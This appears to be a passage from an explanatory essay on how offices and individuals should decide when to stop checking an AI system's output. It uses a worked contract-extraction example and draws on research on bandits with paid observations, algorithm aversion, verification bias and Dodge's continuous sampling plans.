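According to that table, an office with 1,000 contracts should stop after between 30 and 40 clean checks. That is still too early, because valuing a batch of 20 checks assumes the office commits to all of them in advance. In practice, the office can check one more contract, accept the rest if that one is right, and investigate further only if it is wrong.

After 40 clean checks, the estimated error rate is 2%, and one more check, considered on its own, would take 3 minutes more than it saves on average. It has a 2% chance of finding an error, which would raise the estimate to 3.9%. Another 20 checks would then save about 223 minutes, after subtracting the time they take. A 2% chance of saving 223 minutes is worth about 4.5 minutes, which is more than the 3 minutes lost, so the forty-first check is worth making.

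After 60 clean checks, another check is no longer worthwhile. It has a 1 in 70 chance of finding an error. Even if that error revealed the exact error rate with no further work, the knowledge would be worth about 199 minutes, so the expected benefit would be 2.8 minutes, less than the net 3.6 minutes the check takes.

The office can find the exact stopping point by working backwards from the last contract. The greedy rule is right there, because no later contract could benefit from what the office learns from a check. At the second-to-last contract, the office compares accepting with checking, given what it would do next in either case, and it repeats this comparison back to the first contract. With one kind of contract and 1,000 tasks, there are about 500,000 possible records of checks and errors, which a short program can handle easily. An approximate calculation of this kind puts the stopping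 point at around 50 clean checks, compared with 10 or 11 under the greedy rule. The 40 extra checks take 200 minutes and, on the office's own estimates, prevent losses equivalent to about 112 minutes, so the extra assurance takes about an hour and a half on balance.

The office's figure of 50 is close to the 60 clean checks that give 95% confidence in an error rate below 5%, the standard Lijo uses for deciding when a system needs no checking. The agreement is a coincidence, because the confidence standard requires 60 clean checks however many contracts remain. An office with 100 contracts left should stop well before that, and one with 100,000 should continue past 60. The confidence standard has the advantage of needing no prior, while the office's figure depends on its Beta(1,9) prior.

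### Paying to see the result

Krueger and colleagues give a clear mathematical treatment of when to stop paying for information. In their bandit problem, the player knows the number of rounds, n, pays a fee, c, to see a payoff, and tries to maximize total payoff minus fees.

Their measure of failure is regret, with the fees counted in. If the best arm pays an average of μ* per round, regret is the expected total of

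μ* − (payoff received) + (fee, if paid)

over all n rounds. A player who knew the best arm from the start would have no regret. The office's equivalent is knowing the true error rate before the first contract.

The best policy in this bandit is to check for some number of rounds and then stop for good. A player who doesn't check in a round learns nothing, so the next round starts with the same beliefs and one fewer round in which to use new information. That information can't have become more valuable, so a player who was right to stop checking has no reason to start again.

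The same holds for the office, as long as it learns nothing from contracts it accepts unchecked. If it is right to accept contract 51 unchecked, the office has the same record at contract 52 and fewer contracts left, so it should accept that one unchecked too. The office should therefore check every contract up to some point and none after that.

The shape of the best policy doesn't determine when to stop checking, and standard bandit methods fail at this decision. Many of them are optimistic, meaning they try whichever arm might plausibly be best. Checking is never the best action in itself, because it always loses at least c compared with making the same choice without checking, so an optimistic method has no reason to check. Greedy rules also fail, for the reason the office met after 30 clean checks. Working backwards gives the exact answer, but with several unknown arms the number of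 possible records becomes enormous, on the order of a trillion for two arms and 1,000 rounds.

Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a rule of thumb, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The player estimates m, the number of observations in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. Then the player works out the expected regret of committing to the current best arm for all the remaining rounds. The player pays to look as long as

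c × m < α × (expected regret of committing now)

where α is a number the user sets. The left side is the price of changing one's mind and the right side is the price of being wrong.

Adapted to the office, with α set to 1 and the net cost of a check as the fee, the rule stops after about 60 clean checks. That is a little later than the best stopping point of around 50, but much closer to it than the greedy rule's. After 30 clean checks, the formula puts m at 2, so changing its decision would take the office about 5 minutes. Accepting the remaining 970 contracts would lose an average of 312 minutes compared with knowing the true rate, so the office goes on. After about 60 clean checks, m has risen to 10. Changing the decision would now take 36 minutes, more than the average of 35 minutes lost by accepting the remaining contracts, so the office stops.

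Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic against three other ways of deciding when to look, using simulated bandits with 10,000 rounds and fees of 2 and 50. The heuristic never quite beat the best of the three, but it held up better when the fee changed. Two of the others ignored the fee, so they were bound to do badly at some setting. In another test with six arms, the heuristic did slightly better than a stopping time fixed in advance, and the results depended less on α than on the choice of a fixed time. Krueger and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

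### How regret grows

The fee makes worst-case regret grow faster with the length of the job because similar arms are hard to tell apart. If two arms' average payoffs differ by Δ, it takes roughly 1/Δ² observations to see which is better, so halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

In an ordinary bandit, the player learns by pulling the worse arm, and each pull loses only the gap, Δ. Learning takes about 1/Δ² such pulls, so the player loses about 1/Δ in total. A player who never learns loses Δ in every round, or Δn over n rounds. The worst case for the player is the gap at which these two losses are equal, 1/√n, where the regret is about √n.

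With a fee, the player pays c for each observation even when the gap Δ is so small that it hardly matters, so learning costs about c/Δ². Setting this equal to Δn gives a worst-case gap of (c/n)^(1/3) and regret of about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3). Leaving out constant factors, a fee of 1 gives regret of 100 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 32 in the ordinary bandit, and 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000.

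Theorists classify problems like these by how fast the worst-case regret must grow. In the classification Krueger and colleagues use, √n is "easy", n^(2/3) is "hard", and growth in proportion to n is "hopeless", because the player never does any better per round however long the game lasts. An office that accepts every contract from the start and never hears about its errors has made its problem hopeless by choosing not to check. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) also treats paid observations as a problem of the n^(2/3) type, and credits Yevgeny Seldin and colleagues with studying it first. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends the problem to rounds with descriptive features, like a contract's supplier and length.

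The n^(2/3) rate probably doesn't apply to the office, because its 5-minute check also catches errors. The net time lost per check is 5 minutes minus the average time saved by preventing errors. That is 3 minutes at a true error rate of 2%, 1 minute at 4%, and 6 seconds at 4.9%. The loss shrinks as the error rate approaches break-even, as it does in an ordinary bandit, so by the same argument regret should grow like √n. The n^(2/3) rate fits checks that only provide information. For example, an office that audits contracts after acting on them, too late to prevent the loss, loses the full 5 minutes on every check.

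### Why checking declines gradually in practice

In theory, people should check everything up to some point and then stop completely, but a real office is unlikely to stop so suddenly. This is partly because people don't always follow the theory. The sudden stop also depends on assumptions that most workplaces don't meet. When those assumptions are relaxed, even people who behave optimally reduce their checking gradually.

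The first assumption is that the work is all of one kind. Suppose instead that the pile contains 600 standard contracts, 300 with amendments and 100 with negotiated terms, in random order, and the office keeps a separate record for each kind. For simplicity, suppose also that it follows the greedy rule, finds no errors, and stops checking each kind after 11 clean results. It reaches its 11th standard contract after going through about 18 contracts, its 11th amended one after about 37, and its 11th negotiated one after about 110. The share of contracts it checks falls from 100% to 40%, 10% and then zero. With twenty kinds, the decline would look like a smooth curve. Better planning changes the spacing of the steps, because a kind with 600 contracts has a longer horizon than one with 100 and warrants a longer clean run before checking stops.

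Frazier and Powell point out that when someone is choosing the best of many similar alternatives and can take only a limited number of measurements, it is often better to ignore some alternatives completely than to measure all of them a little. Because of the S-curve, a few observations of each may not change any decision. The result doesn't carry over exactly, because the office has to decide about every kind of contract, not just find one good one. But if it can do 20 more checks after the greedy stopping point, doing all 20 on the largest kind may be more useful than doing five on each of four kinds.

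Different users also stop at different times, so the average amount of checking falls gradually even though each person stops all at once. Suppose a hundred people use the same system on the same sort of work, all start from Beta(1,9), and all follow the greedy rule. If the true error rate is 2%, about 80 of them have eleven clean checks in a row and stop there. Another 12 meet one error early on and stop after 31 checks, 4 stop after 51, and the remaining 4 go on for longer. The average would fall more smoothly if people also had different priors, losses and horizons.

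Biswas found something similar in simulation, though for a different reason. In that model, seeing colleagues accept AI output unchecked makes a user more likely to do the same, and a whole population can in theory flip abruptly from careful to careless use. In simulations with 400 users who differed in ability, checking skill and trust, this feedback was strong enough to meet one necessary condition for a flip, yet the population shifted smoothly. Biswas attributes this partly to the differences between users. A smooth decline in an organisation's checking is therefore weak evidence of how any one person in it decides.

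The horizon, or the amount of work still to come, is rarely known either. Krueger and colleagues' argument for stopping permanently relies on the horizon getting shorter with every round. An office that has checked 30 contracts without finding an error and expects only 400 more would not gain from checking another 20. If the company then buys a competitor and 3,000 more contracts arrive, the same 20 checks are well worth making. Their results would now apply to many more contracts, so checking should start again. People who revise their estimates of the remaining work will stop and restart checking, which looks inconsistent but need not be.

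The argument for stopping also assumes that the office's belief about the system stays the same while nobody checks. That assumption fails if the developer might update the system or the contracts might change. The longer the office then goes without checking, the less certain it becomes and the more valuable another check is. Under those conditions the best policy never stops checks entirely, and the office has reason to keep checking a few contracts drawn at random. The belief can also change if the office learns something from the contracts it accepts. For example, an office that hears about some of its errors from angry suppliers might restart its checks after two complaints in a week.

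Finally, a reviewer can spend less time on each check instead of stopping altogether. The office's check takes a fixed 5 minutes, but in Lijo's model a reviewer chooses how long to spend on each draft, and the best time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. At the costs that put his break-even rate at 0.85%, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes a draft at a 10% error rate, 9 at 5%, 4 at 2%, and less than one at 1%. Checking time therefore falls gradually towards zero as the record improves. This result depends on an assumed relationship between time spent and errors found, and Lijo reports that the logarithmic law fails under others. The AI reviewer in his experiment didn't reduce its checking gradually either, and tended to check everything or nothing. An office could get some of the same effect by dropping terms one at a time, for instance by continuing to check price caps after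 it has stopped checking renewal dates.

Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method, also reduces checking gradually. The user draws one plausible error rate at random from the current belief and acts as if it were true. For the office, this means checking each contract with a probability equal to the chance that the true rate is above 5%. That chance is 63% at the start, 38% after ten clean checks, 14% after 30 and 5% after 50. The method is easy to follow, and the office never quite stops learning, but it leaves some contracts unchecked at the start, when every contract is worth checking.

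Checking can also decline gradually for reasons unrelated to learning. *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, a blog post, argues without data that telling students to verify everything weakens the habit. Students who keep checking and finding nothing see no reward for the effort and eventually stop. On this account the clean checks act like punishment, whereas in the office's model they are evidence. Both predict less checking after a clean run, but they differ on what happens when the stakes rise or a new pile of work arrives. Someone who has been keeping count would start checking again, while someone who has lost the habit probably wouldn't.

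### Planning ahead against one-step rules

Planning several checks ahead beats considering one at a time in the office's calculation, but a test on software shows that the advantage depends on the situation. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, studied AI systems that write code and must decide whether a piece of code is good enough to put through a full test.

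The controller keeps an estimate of whether the current code is correct. It can run an unreliable check (a syntax test, a small set of public tests, or another AI model's opinion), ask for the code to be rewritten, run full verification, or give up. A verified correct solution earns 100 points, and every action deducts some. In one setting, full verification deducts 90 points, a rewrite 10, and each unreliable check between 1 and 5. In another, full verification deducts 5.

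Papamarkou and colleagues compared two versions of the controller. The greedy version looks one step ahead and values each action as though verification came next. The planning version looks three steps ahead and uses measured probabilities that a rewrite will fix broken code or break working code. They also compared both with simpler policies, such as verifying everything or running the public tests first and verifying only code that passes. The comparison covered nine sets of programming tasks, with code from six AI models. They estimated the probabilities on three-quarters of the tasks and scored the policies on the rest.

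On the two sets drawn from SWE-Bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects, the greedy and planning controllers scored the same for all six models, so looking further ahead made no difference. The penalty for verification was high there, and both controllers scored between 43 and 75 points per task better than verifying everything. Most of that advantage probably came from declining to verify at all. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, got about 21% of these repairs right at the first attempt on SWE-Bench Lite. Verifying every repair earns about 21 points per task and loses 90, for a net loss of around 69, while giving up immediately scores zero. The controllers' advantage for that model was 67 points. A much simpler rule could also have skipped verification when the penalty was too high for such unreliable code.

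Planning ahead did help on other tasks. On a set of medium-difficulty programming problems, the greedy controller scored 16 to 19 points worse than verifying everything for four of the six models, while the planning controller scored about 2 points better. Papamarkou and colleagues attribute the difference to rewriting. Planning helps when a rewrite has a reasonable chance of fixing broken code, about 15% or more, because only a controller that looks several steps ahead can account for the value of checking, rewriting and checking again. On the hardest problems the chance was about 7%, and the two controllers made the same choices across the range of verification costs tested.

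Simple rules often did as well as either controller. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises that the six models got right 84% to 94% of the time, neither controller improved on verifying everything, while running the public tests first did about 3 points better for four of the models. Across 7,020 combinations of task set, model, verification cost and reward, the best method varied with the cost of full verification relative to the reward. When that cost was less than about a tenth of the reward, verifying everything usually did best. Between a tenth and roughly the whole reward, the public-test rule tended to match or slightly beat the controllers. Above that, the controllers did best, and the planning version did measurably better than the greedy one.

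Papamarkou and colleagues measured the reliability of the models and the cheap checks beforehand and held it fixed, so evidence about one piece of code didn't change the controller's estimates for the next. They tested how far ahead to plan about a single output, while the office plans over a whole pile of contracts, where each check improves the estimate for all those still to come. Their results therefore don't show that a greedy rule is good enough for deciding when to stop checking everything. They do give a reason to work out how much planning ahead would help before building anything elaborate. For the office, it helps a good deal with 1,000 contracts, but hardly at all with 50 left after 30 clean checks.

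## How learning from checks goes wrong

An office that follows a sensible stopping rule can still misjudge how reliable its system is. The results of a few checks may be mostly luck, and no record includes the errors that nobody found. These problems push the estimated error rate in predictable directions, so the office can often allow for them.

### Lucky runs

Suppose the system gets 10% of contracts wrong. It would still pass eleven checks in a row, the point where the greedy rule stops checking, 31% of the time. The office would then accept the other 989 contracts unchecked and lose an average of 10 minutes on each, when checking would take 5. That is about 82 hours more than checking them all would take, and the office wouldn't find out because it had stopped checking.

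Other offices find an early error and stop checking later, after enough clean checks have lowered their estimate of the error rate. Including these offices, about 39% of those that follow the greedy rule end up accepting the output of a system that errs at twice the break-even rate.

A longer run of clean checks makes this much less likely:

| True error rate | Extra loss per contract if accepted (minutes) | Chance of 11 clean checks | Chance of 30 | Chance of 50 |
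|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 | 51% | 16% | 5% |
| 10% | 5 | 31% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15 | 9% | 0.1% | almost nil |

Systems with error rates in the middle of the table do the most damage under the greedy rule. A system with a 20% error rate usually makes a mistake within the first eleven checks, and one with a 6% rate does little harm even if the office stops checking it. At 10%, stopping after the first eleven clean checks loses an average of 26 hours across all offices, including those that aren't misled. Requiring 30 clean checks reduces the average loss to about three and a half hours.

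The extra checks lose the office little time overall. Going from 10 clean checks to 30 takes 100 minutes. If every check comes up clean, the office's estimate falls from 5% to 2.5% along the way, and on those estimates the checks prevent about 71 minutes of losses, so the office loses a net 29 minutes. At the tenth check, before the office knows the later results, the expected net loss is zero, because the 5% estimate is exactly the break-even rate.

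Once an office stops checking, it can't tell whether its clean run came from luck or a good system, so before stopping it has to look at whether the upper limit on the error rate is still far above break-even. After eleven clean checks the 95% upper limit is 24%, nearly five times the break-even rate, and under the office's own prior there is still a 36% chance that accepting everything is a mistake. Checking for longer doesn't completely remove the problem. An office unlucky enough to see 50 clean checks from a system with a 10% error rate ends up with an estimate of 1.7%, further from the truth than its estimate of 4.8% after eleven. The main protection against this is to keep checking a few contracts at random.

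Another remedy, for a company with many teams, is to divide the teams' total errors by their total checks. Suppose a hundred teams follow the greedy rule with the same system, which has a 10% error rate. Averaging the teams' observed error rates gives about 6.4%, because the teams that stopped early contribute rates at or near zero. Dividing total errors by total checks gives about 10%, because those teams made few checks and so count for little in the total.

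### Giving up after early errors

Early errors can also stop users from learning how reliable a system is, because those who go back to doing the work by hand get no more evidence about it.

Even at a true error rate of 2%, about one office in ten finds an error in its first five contracts. If such an office gives up on the system and extracts terms by hand at 20 minutes per contract, it spends 15 minutes more on each contract than checking would take, or about 250 hours over the pile. If reading takes 4 minutes and a repair takes 10, giving up would be hard to justify even if every extraction were wrong, because checking and repairing would still be faster than extracting by hand.

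When people drop an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it would still help them on average, psychologists call it algorithm aversion. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits* that near-optimal learning can produce this behavior without any prejudice against machines. In their moving-dots experiment, 40 participants each judged 240 displays. For each one, they answered alone, rated their confidence, and then chose whether to see the AI's answer. Participants were right 69% of the time alone, and the simulated AI was right 81% of the time. Requests for advice still fell during the session. Some participants stopped asking after a few displays, while others asked until the end.

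The model gives each simulated person two beta distributions, one for their own accuracy and one for the AI's. The person's own starts at Beta(7,4), where the first number counts right answers. This is a fairly confident belief that they do better than chance. The AI's starts at Beta(0.1,0.1), which is almost no opinion. On each display, the person takes the 90th percentile of each distribution as an optimistic estimate of accuracy and subtracts 0.1 from the AI's for the effort of asking. They answer alone or ask the AI, depending on which estimate is higher, and update the AI's distribution only if they ask.

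Because the starting belief is so weak, the first answer matters a great deal. The 90th percentile for the AI starts close to 1, so the person asks. If the answer is wrong, the distribution becomes Beta(0.1,1.1) and its 90th percentile drops to about 0.31, or 0.21 after the deduction. The person's own 90th percentile is about 0.81, and ordinary variation in their own results won't close that gap. One simulated participant shown by Kumar and colleagues asked once, got a wrong answer and never asked again. With an AI that is right 81% of the time, about a fifth of simulated users would stop asking after a single answer. They all started with identical beliefs, so the large differences between them came only from the results they happened to see.

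Kumar and colleagues compare their model with the real participants only on general patterns and leave precise fitting for later work. The AI was 12 percentage points more accurate than the participants, but the model deducts 10 for asking, so a simulated user who gives up on the AI loses very little on average. The model shows that one early error can end the learning, but it makes giving up look more reasonable than it would be for someone who gained more from the tool.

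Participants also asked for advice more often when they were less confident, which could have distorted what they learned. In the workshop version of the study by Kumar and colleagues, the AI was right on 93% of the easier displays and 69% of the harder ones, compared with 78% and 61% for participants. If participants felt unsure mostly on the harder displays, they mostly saw the AI's advice where it was less accurate. A participant who didn't allow for difficulty would then underestimate the AI's accuracy. This is an inference from the averages, and the experiment didn't test it.

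An office that has gone back to working by hand can avoid the trap by running the system in the background and comparing its output with the terms that staff have already extracted. Each comparison takes a minute or two because the staff's work serves as an answer key.

### Why a good learner can stop with the wrong estimate

Someone who learns perfectly well can still stop learning at a bad time. De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, proves this for a walker who returns to camp each day either through long grass, which may hide a snake, or by a detour. He learns about the chance of a snake only by crossing the grass, and he wants the highest total payoff over time, with later days counting for less.

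The best strategy uses the Gittins index, a score for the risky option that includes both its expected payoff and the value of what the walker would learn from it. He crosses as long as the index is above the payoff of the detour. A safe crossing never lowers the index, so he switches to the detour only after a bite. After switching, he sees no more outcomes from crossing, so his estimate never changes and he takes the detour forever.

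The critical chance of a snake is the one at which crossing and taking the detour are equally good. It equals how much worse the detour is than a safe crossing, divided by how much worse a bite is than a safe crossing, the same kind of ratio as the office's c/L. The index is never lower than the expected payoff of a single crossing, so if the walker gives up, his estimate must have reached or passed the critical chance. De Lara's theorem follows. When the true chance is at or below the critical one, a walker who gives up has overestimated the danger (or got it exactly right, if his estimate and the true chance both equal the critical one), and one who never gives up eventually estimates it accurately.

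Suppose a detour takes the walker 5 minutes, a bite loses him 100 minutes, and the true chance of a snake is 2%. He starts from Beta(1,24), an estimate of 4%, and a snake bites him on his second crossing. His estimate rises to 2/27, or 7.4%. If that is enough to make him stop crossing, his estimate will stay at 7.4% for the rest of his life. His reasoning is sound, because he could learn more only by risking more bites.

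The theorem describes people who learn about an AI system by relying on it, such as someone who runs the code it writes and sees whether it fails. They tend to stop using the system after a failure, and if it was worth using, they are left with too low an opinion of it.

The same argument gives the opposite result for the office, because it learns from the cautious option, checking. A check is worth making whenever the estimated error rate is above 5%, so an office that makes the best decisions stops only once its estimate is at or below 5%. It also stops only after a clean check, since finding an error would have given it more reason to continue. So if the true error rate is above 5%, every office that has stopped underestimates it. Better planning makes stopping in this situation less common, but the offices that do stop still underestimate the rate.

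### Learning only from the cases you act on

So far, the learner has either looked at everything or stopped looking. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) study a decision maker who never stops learning but sees the truth only in some cases. Their example is a doctor who decides whether patients need a biopsy. She finds out whether a patient had cancer, and so whether the machine's recommendation was right, only if she orders the biopsy.

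In each case, the doctor has her own judgement (biopsy or not) and the machine's. She knows how accurate she is, and how accurate a better and a worse machine would be, but not which of the two she has. Her belief about the machine is the probability that it is the better one. She combines the two judgements to estimate the chance of cancer, and orders a biopsy if it is high enough. When the two judgements disagreed, she would follow the machine's if she were sure it was the better one, and her own if she were sure it was the worse one.

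The doctor uses Bayes' rule to update her belief about whether the machine is better than she is, but only when she orders a biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias. They prove that she may stay undecided forever about a machine that is better than she is, or become convinced that a worse one is better. Which mistake she risks depends on how common the disease is.

The appendix to the paper by de Véricourt and Gurkan gives formulas for when each failure happens. The following numbers are invented to illustrate them. Say the doctor is right about 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of those without. The better machine is right about 90% of each group, and the worse one 70%. One patient in ten has cancer, and she orders a biopsy when she puts the chance at 10% or more. With these numbers she follows the machine when her belief is above 50% and her own judgement when it is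 below. While she follows the machine, 100 patients would on average look like this:

| | Better machine | Worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer flagged (out of 10) | 9 | 7 |
| Healthy patients flagged (out of 90) | 9 | 27 |
| Healthy patients cleared, whom she never tests | 81 | 63 |
| Share of biopsies that find cancer | 50% | 21% |

Each flagged patient who turns out to have cancer multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm divides those odds by 3, because the worse machine flags three times as many healthy patients. If she has the better machine, she sees about as many false alarms as cancers, so her belief that it is the better one falls. The best evidence in its favour is the 81 healthy patients it correctly clears, compared with 63 for the worse machine, but she doesn't test those patients and gives them no weight.

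Once her belief drops below 50%, she goes back to her own judgement and orders a biopsy for anyone she suspects. For those patients she finds out whether the machine was right, even when it didn't recommend a biopsy. The comparison is now fair, so the better machine does well and her belief climbs back above 50%. She then follows the machine again, the false alarms lower her belief, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. In the long run she follows the better machine for about 28% of patients, and for the rest she overrules it whenever they disagree. She makes the right decision about 83% of the time, compared with 90% if she always followed it.

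Let s be the share of sick patients a machine flags, f the share of healthy patients it flags, and p the share of patients who are sick. A doctor with the better machine hesitates forever when

p × s(better) × ln[s(better)/s(worse)] ≤ (1 − p) × f(better) × ln[f(worse)/f(better)]

The left side, here 0.023 per patient, is the average evidence for the machine from the cancers it catches. The right side, here 0.099, is the average evidence against it from its false alarms. The two sides are equal when about 33% of patients are sick, and when more are sick she eventually recognises the better machine.

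With the worse machine, she can go wrong when the disease is common. The same comparison, using the worse machine's own s and f for how often she sees each outcome, gives a cut-off of about 65% of patients being sick. Below it, she eventually learns that the machine is worse. Above it, she may become certain that it is better. Suppose 80% of the patients at a specialist clinic are sick, and she acts when she puts the chance of disease at 80% or more. Out of 100 patients, the worse machine correctly flags 56 and raises 6 false alarms, which looks impressive. It also misses 24 sick patients, whom she doesn't test while she follows it. If she starts out 60% sure that the machine is the better one, she ends up wrongly convinced roughly three times in four. If she starts at 40%, this happens about four times in ten. When between 33% and 65% of patients are sick, she gets the right answer whichever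 machine she has.

Mistrust of the machine can improve or worsen these results. In one version of the model, the doctor gives extra weight to the machine's mistakes. In the example with 10% of patients sick, if she counts each mistake at more than about 2.1 times its proper weight, she permanently rejects the better machine instead of wavering over it. In the clinic where 80% are sick, about the same degree of mistrust is enough to keep her from accepting the worse machine, but it also creates a chance that she rejects the better one.

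In another version of the model, the doctor doesn't know whether to act only when she and the machine both suspect the disease, or whenever either of them does. Once she leans towards waiting for agreement, she orders biopsies only for patients they both flagged. Waiting for agreement is the right rule if the machine is the type that flags more patients, so every biopsy strengthens her belief in that rule, whatever the biopsy finds. If the disease is rare enough, she always becomes convinced that she should wait for agreement, even when she shouldn't.

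Both failures disappear if she sees the truth in every case, or if she also learns from the patients she didn't test, since how often the machine clears patients and how often it agrees with her are evidence of its quality. In the example with 10% sick, giving those patients about 43% of their proper weight is enough for her to recognise the better machine. In a summary published by the business school ESMT Berlin, Gurkan recommends "complete learning with the machines constantly, not just selectively."

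How much these results apply to real doctors depends on whether they ignore untested patients. The model also assumes that the doctor never orders a biopsy just to learn about the machine. In the example, she could avoid the problem fairly simply by following the machine for 40 biopsies and counting how many found cancer. She would expect about 20 with the better machine and 8 with the worse one, so she could probably tell which one she had. Her mistake is to judge the false alarms one at a time, as if she were also seeing the machine's correct all-clears.

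The office could make the same mistake. Suppose the system flags contracts that renew automatically, and staff open only the contracts it flags. Out of 1,000 contracts, 100 renew automatically, and the system flags 70 of those and 2 others by mistake. The record shows 2 errors in 72 checks, or 2.8%, which looks excellent. But the system has missed 30% of the renewals, and the office won't find out about them until the invoices arrive. A record that contains only one kind of error is a sign of this problem. The office can fix it by also checking a random sample of the contracts the system didn't flag.

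### Counting missed errors as successes

An office can also go wrong by counting outputs as correct because nobody complained. Suppose it has checked 50 contracts and found errors in 5. With a Beta(1,9) prior, its estimated error rate is 6/60, or 10%. In a busy month it accepts the next 200 contracts unchecked, and no problems come up. If it adds those 200 to its record as clean, the estimate drops to 6/260, or 2.3%, and the office stops checking.

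An accepted contract in which no error has surfaced is some evidence of reliability, but much weaker evidence than a clean check. If one error in twenty comes to light within a month, 200 such contracts are about as informative as 10 clean checks, and the corrected estimate is 6/70, or 8.6%. An office that doesn't know how often its errors surface should leave accepted contracts out of its record.

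Checks can miss errors too. If a reviewer catches only half of them, the observed error rate is half the true one, so 4 errors in 100 checks would mean a true rate of about 8%. The true rate is the observed rate divided by the share of errors that the reviewer catches. With the same reviewer, 60 clean checks also support a ceiling of 10% on the error rate instead of 5%, and an office that starts from a Beta(1,9) prior should estimate a rate of about 4.1% after 30 clean checks instead of 2.5%.

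The office can still use the uncorrected record to choose between accepting a contract unchecked and giving it the same flawed check. A check that catches half the errors halves the observed error rate, but it also prevents only half the losses, so the two effects cancel. The observed 4% is below the 5% break-even rate, so the office should accept.

The uncorrected record is misleading when the office has other options. Suppose a more careful check takes 7 minutes and finds every error. With a true error rate of 8%, accepting a contract unchecked loses 8 minutes on average. The usual check takes 5 minutes and leaves 4 minutes of expected losses, for a total of 9. The careful check is the best choice because it takes only 7. An office that believed the observed 4% would think that accepting lost only 4 minutes, and would reject the careful check.

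To find out how many errors its reviewers miss, the office can have two people check the same contracts separately. Suppose they check 200 contracts, and the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 10 errors, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. If so, the 12 she found are about 60% of the total, which would be about 20, or 10% of contracts instead of the 6% she recorded. This is probably still an underestimate, because both reviewers will tend to miss the errors that are hard for anyone to spot.

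Warning signs can appear before the office tries anything like this. Suppliers may complain about contracts that a reviewer had passed, or reviewers may start spending two minutes on a check that used to take five.

### A simulation of overreliance

Biswas simulated users who draw overly optimistic conclusions from answers they accept unchecked, and measured how far this shifts their trust in the AI. Trust is the probability a user assigns to an answer being correct, plus half the probability they assign to it being partly correct.

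In Biswas's simulation, trust in a poor AI ended at 0.497 when users learned by checking and 0.534 when they didn't. The gap is small, and it follows from the assumption that unchecked answers look better than they are, so the simulation shows what such learning would lead to but isn't evidence that people learn this way. Biswas chose the parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

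Copying other people did much more damage. As the influence of seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked rose from zero to its strongest setting, the share of answers that users checked fell from 29% to 0.2%. This influence acted directly on users' choices, so checking could collapse without any new evidence that the AI was reliable.

In a test at a moderate setting, users checked about 4% of answers. Cutting the cost of checking to a quarter raised that share only to 12% and didn't reduce the losses from poor choices. Letting users see their colleagues' checks raised it to nearly 100% when those checks strongly affected users' choices, but the recovery was only partial when the effect was weaker.

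Average trust also depended on whether users shared results or opinions. When users learned from each other's results, giving the best-connected users far too much initial trust barely changed the average (0.516 instead of 0.513). When they adopted each other's opinions instead, putting trusting users in those positions raised the average from 0.530 to 0.549, and putting cautious users there lowered it to 0.455. In an office, a colleague can add "40 checked, 2 errors" to their own count, but "we've found it very reliable" could come from someone who stopped checking after eleven contracts.

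## Choosing which outputs to check after full checking ends

The office has reason never to stop checking completely if the system or the contracts might change. Suppose it has stopped checking after 50 clean results, with 950 contracts to go, and the system gets 1% of contracts wrong. Suppose also that once in every 2,000 contracts, on average, something raises the error rate to 20%, such as an unfamiliar kind of contract or a silent update (a change to the system that the developer doesn't tell users about). After about 470 unchecked contracts, there is a 21% chance that this has already happened, and the expected error rate is back up to 5%. The office should then start checking again, even though it has seen no errors.

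Over all 950 contracts, the chance of a change is 38%. An office that never checks again loses, on average, about 48 hours more than one that could notice a change immediately. An office that checks a random tenth of the contracts, and goes back to checking everything when it finds an error, loses only about 11 hours more than the office that notices immediately. These random checks after full checking ends are called spot checks.

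### Dodge's plan

Harold Dodge, a quality-control engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a schedule for spot checks in 1943. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains that he designed it for separate items coming off a production line. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row, i, are good, and then checks only a fraction f of the items. After finding a bad one, the inspector checks every item again until another i in a row are good.

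The amount of checking depends on how long each phase lasts. According to Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, Dodge assumed independent errors at a constant rate q. A stretch of full checking then lasts (1 − (1 − q)^i) / (q(1 − q)^i) items on average. A stretch of spot checks lasts 1/(fq) items, and the inspector checks 1/q of them. Dividing the items checked by the items produced gives the average share checked:

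F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^i)

The inspector corrects every error found, so errors remain only in unchecked items. Unchecked items with errors make up q(1 − F) of all items.

Suppose the office requires 30 clean checks in a row and then checks 10% of contracts:

| True error rate | Share checked | Contracts accepted with an error | Minutes lost per contract | Minutes lost under the better of "check all" and "accept all" |
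|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2% | 17% | 1.7% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5% | 34% | 3.3% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 72% | 2.8% | 6.4 | 5 |
| 20% | 99% | 0.2% | 5.2 | 5 |

At a 2% error rate, a stretch of full checking lasts about 42 contracts and a stretch of spot checking lasts about 500. At 10%, full checking lasts about 226 contracts and spot checking about 100. Because the office checks more as the system gets worse, the share of contracts accepted with an error peaks at 3.5%, when the true error rate is about 6.7%, and then falls. Dodge built his plans around this maximum, so an inspector could choose i and f to keep it below a set limit without knowing q.

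If the error rate is constant, either checking everything or accepting everything does at least as well as the plan. Hryniewicz reports a general proof that sampling can be the cheapest policy only if the error rate fluctuates around the break-even rate. With these settings, the office spends up to 1.4 minutes per contract on protection against such fluctuations. Hryniewicz's own 1988 calculation assumes that the error rate is constant within each long segment of production and changes only between segments. The best plan for each segment began with a long run of full checking and then spot-checked a very small fraction, much like an office that ends full checking once and never resumes it.

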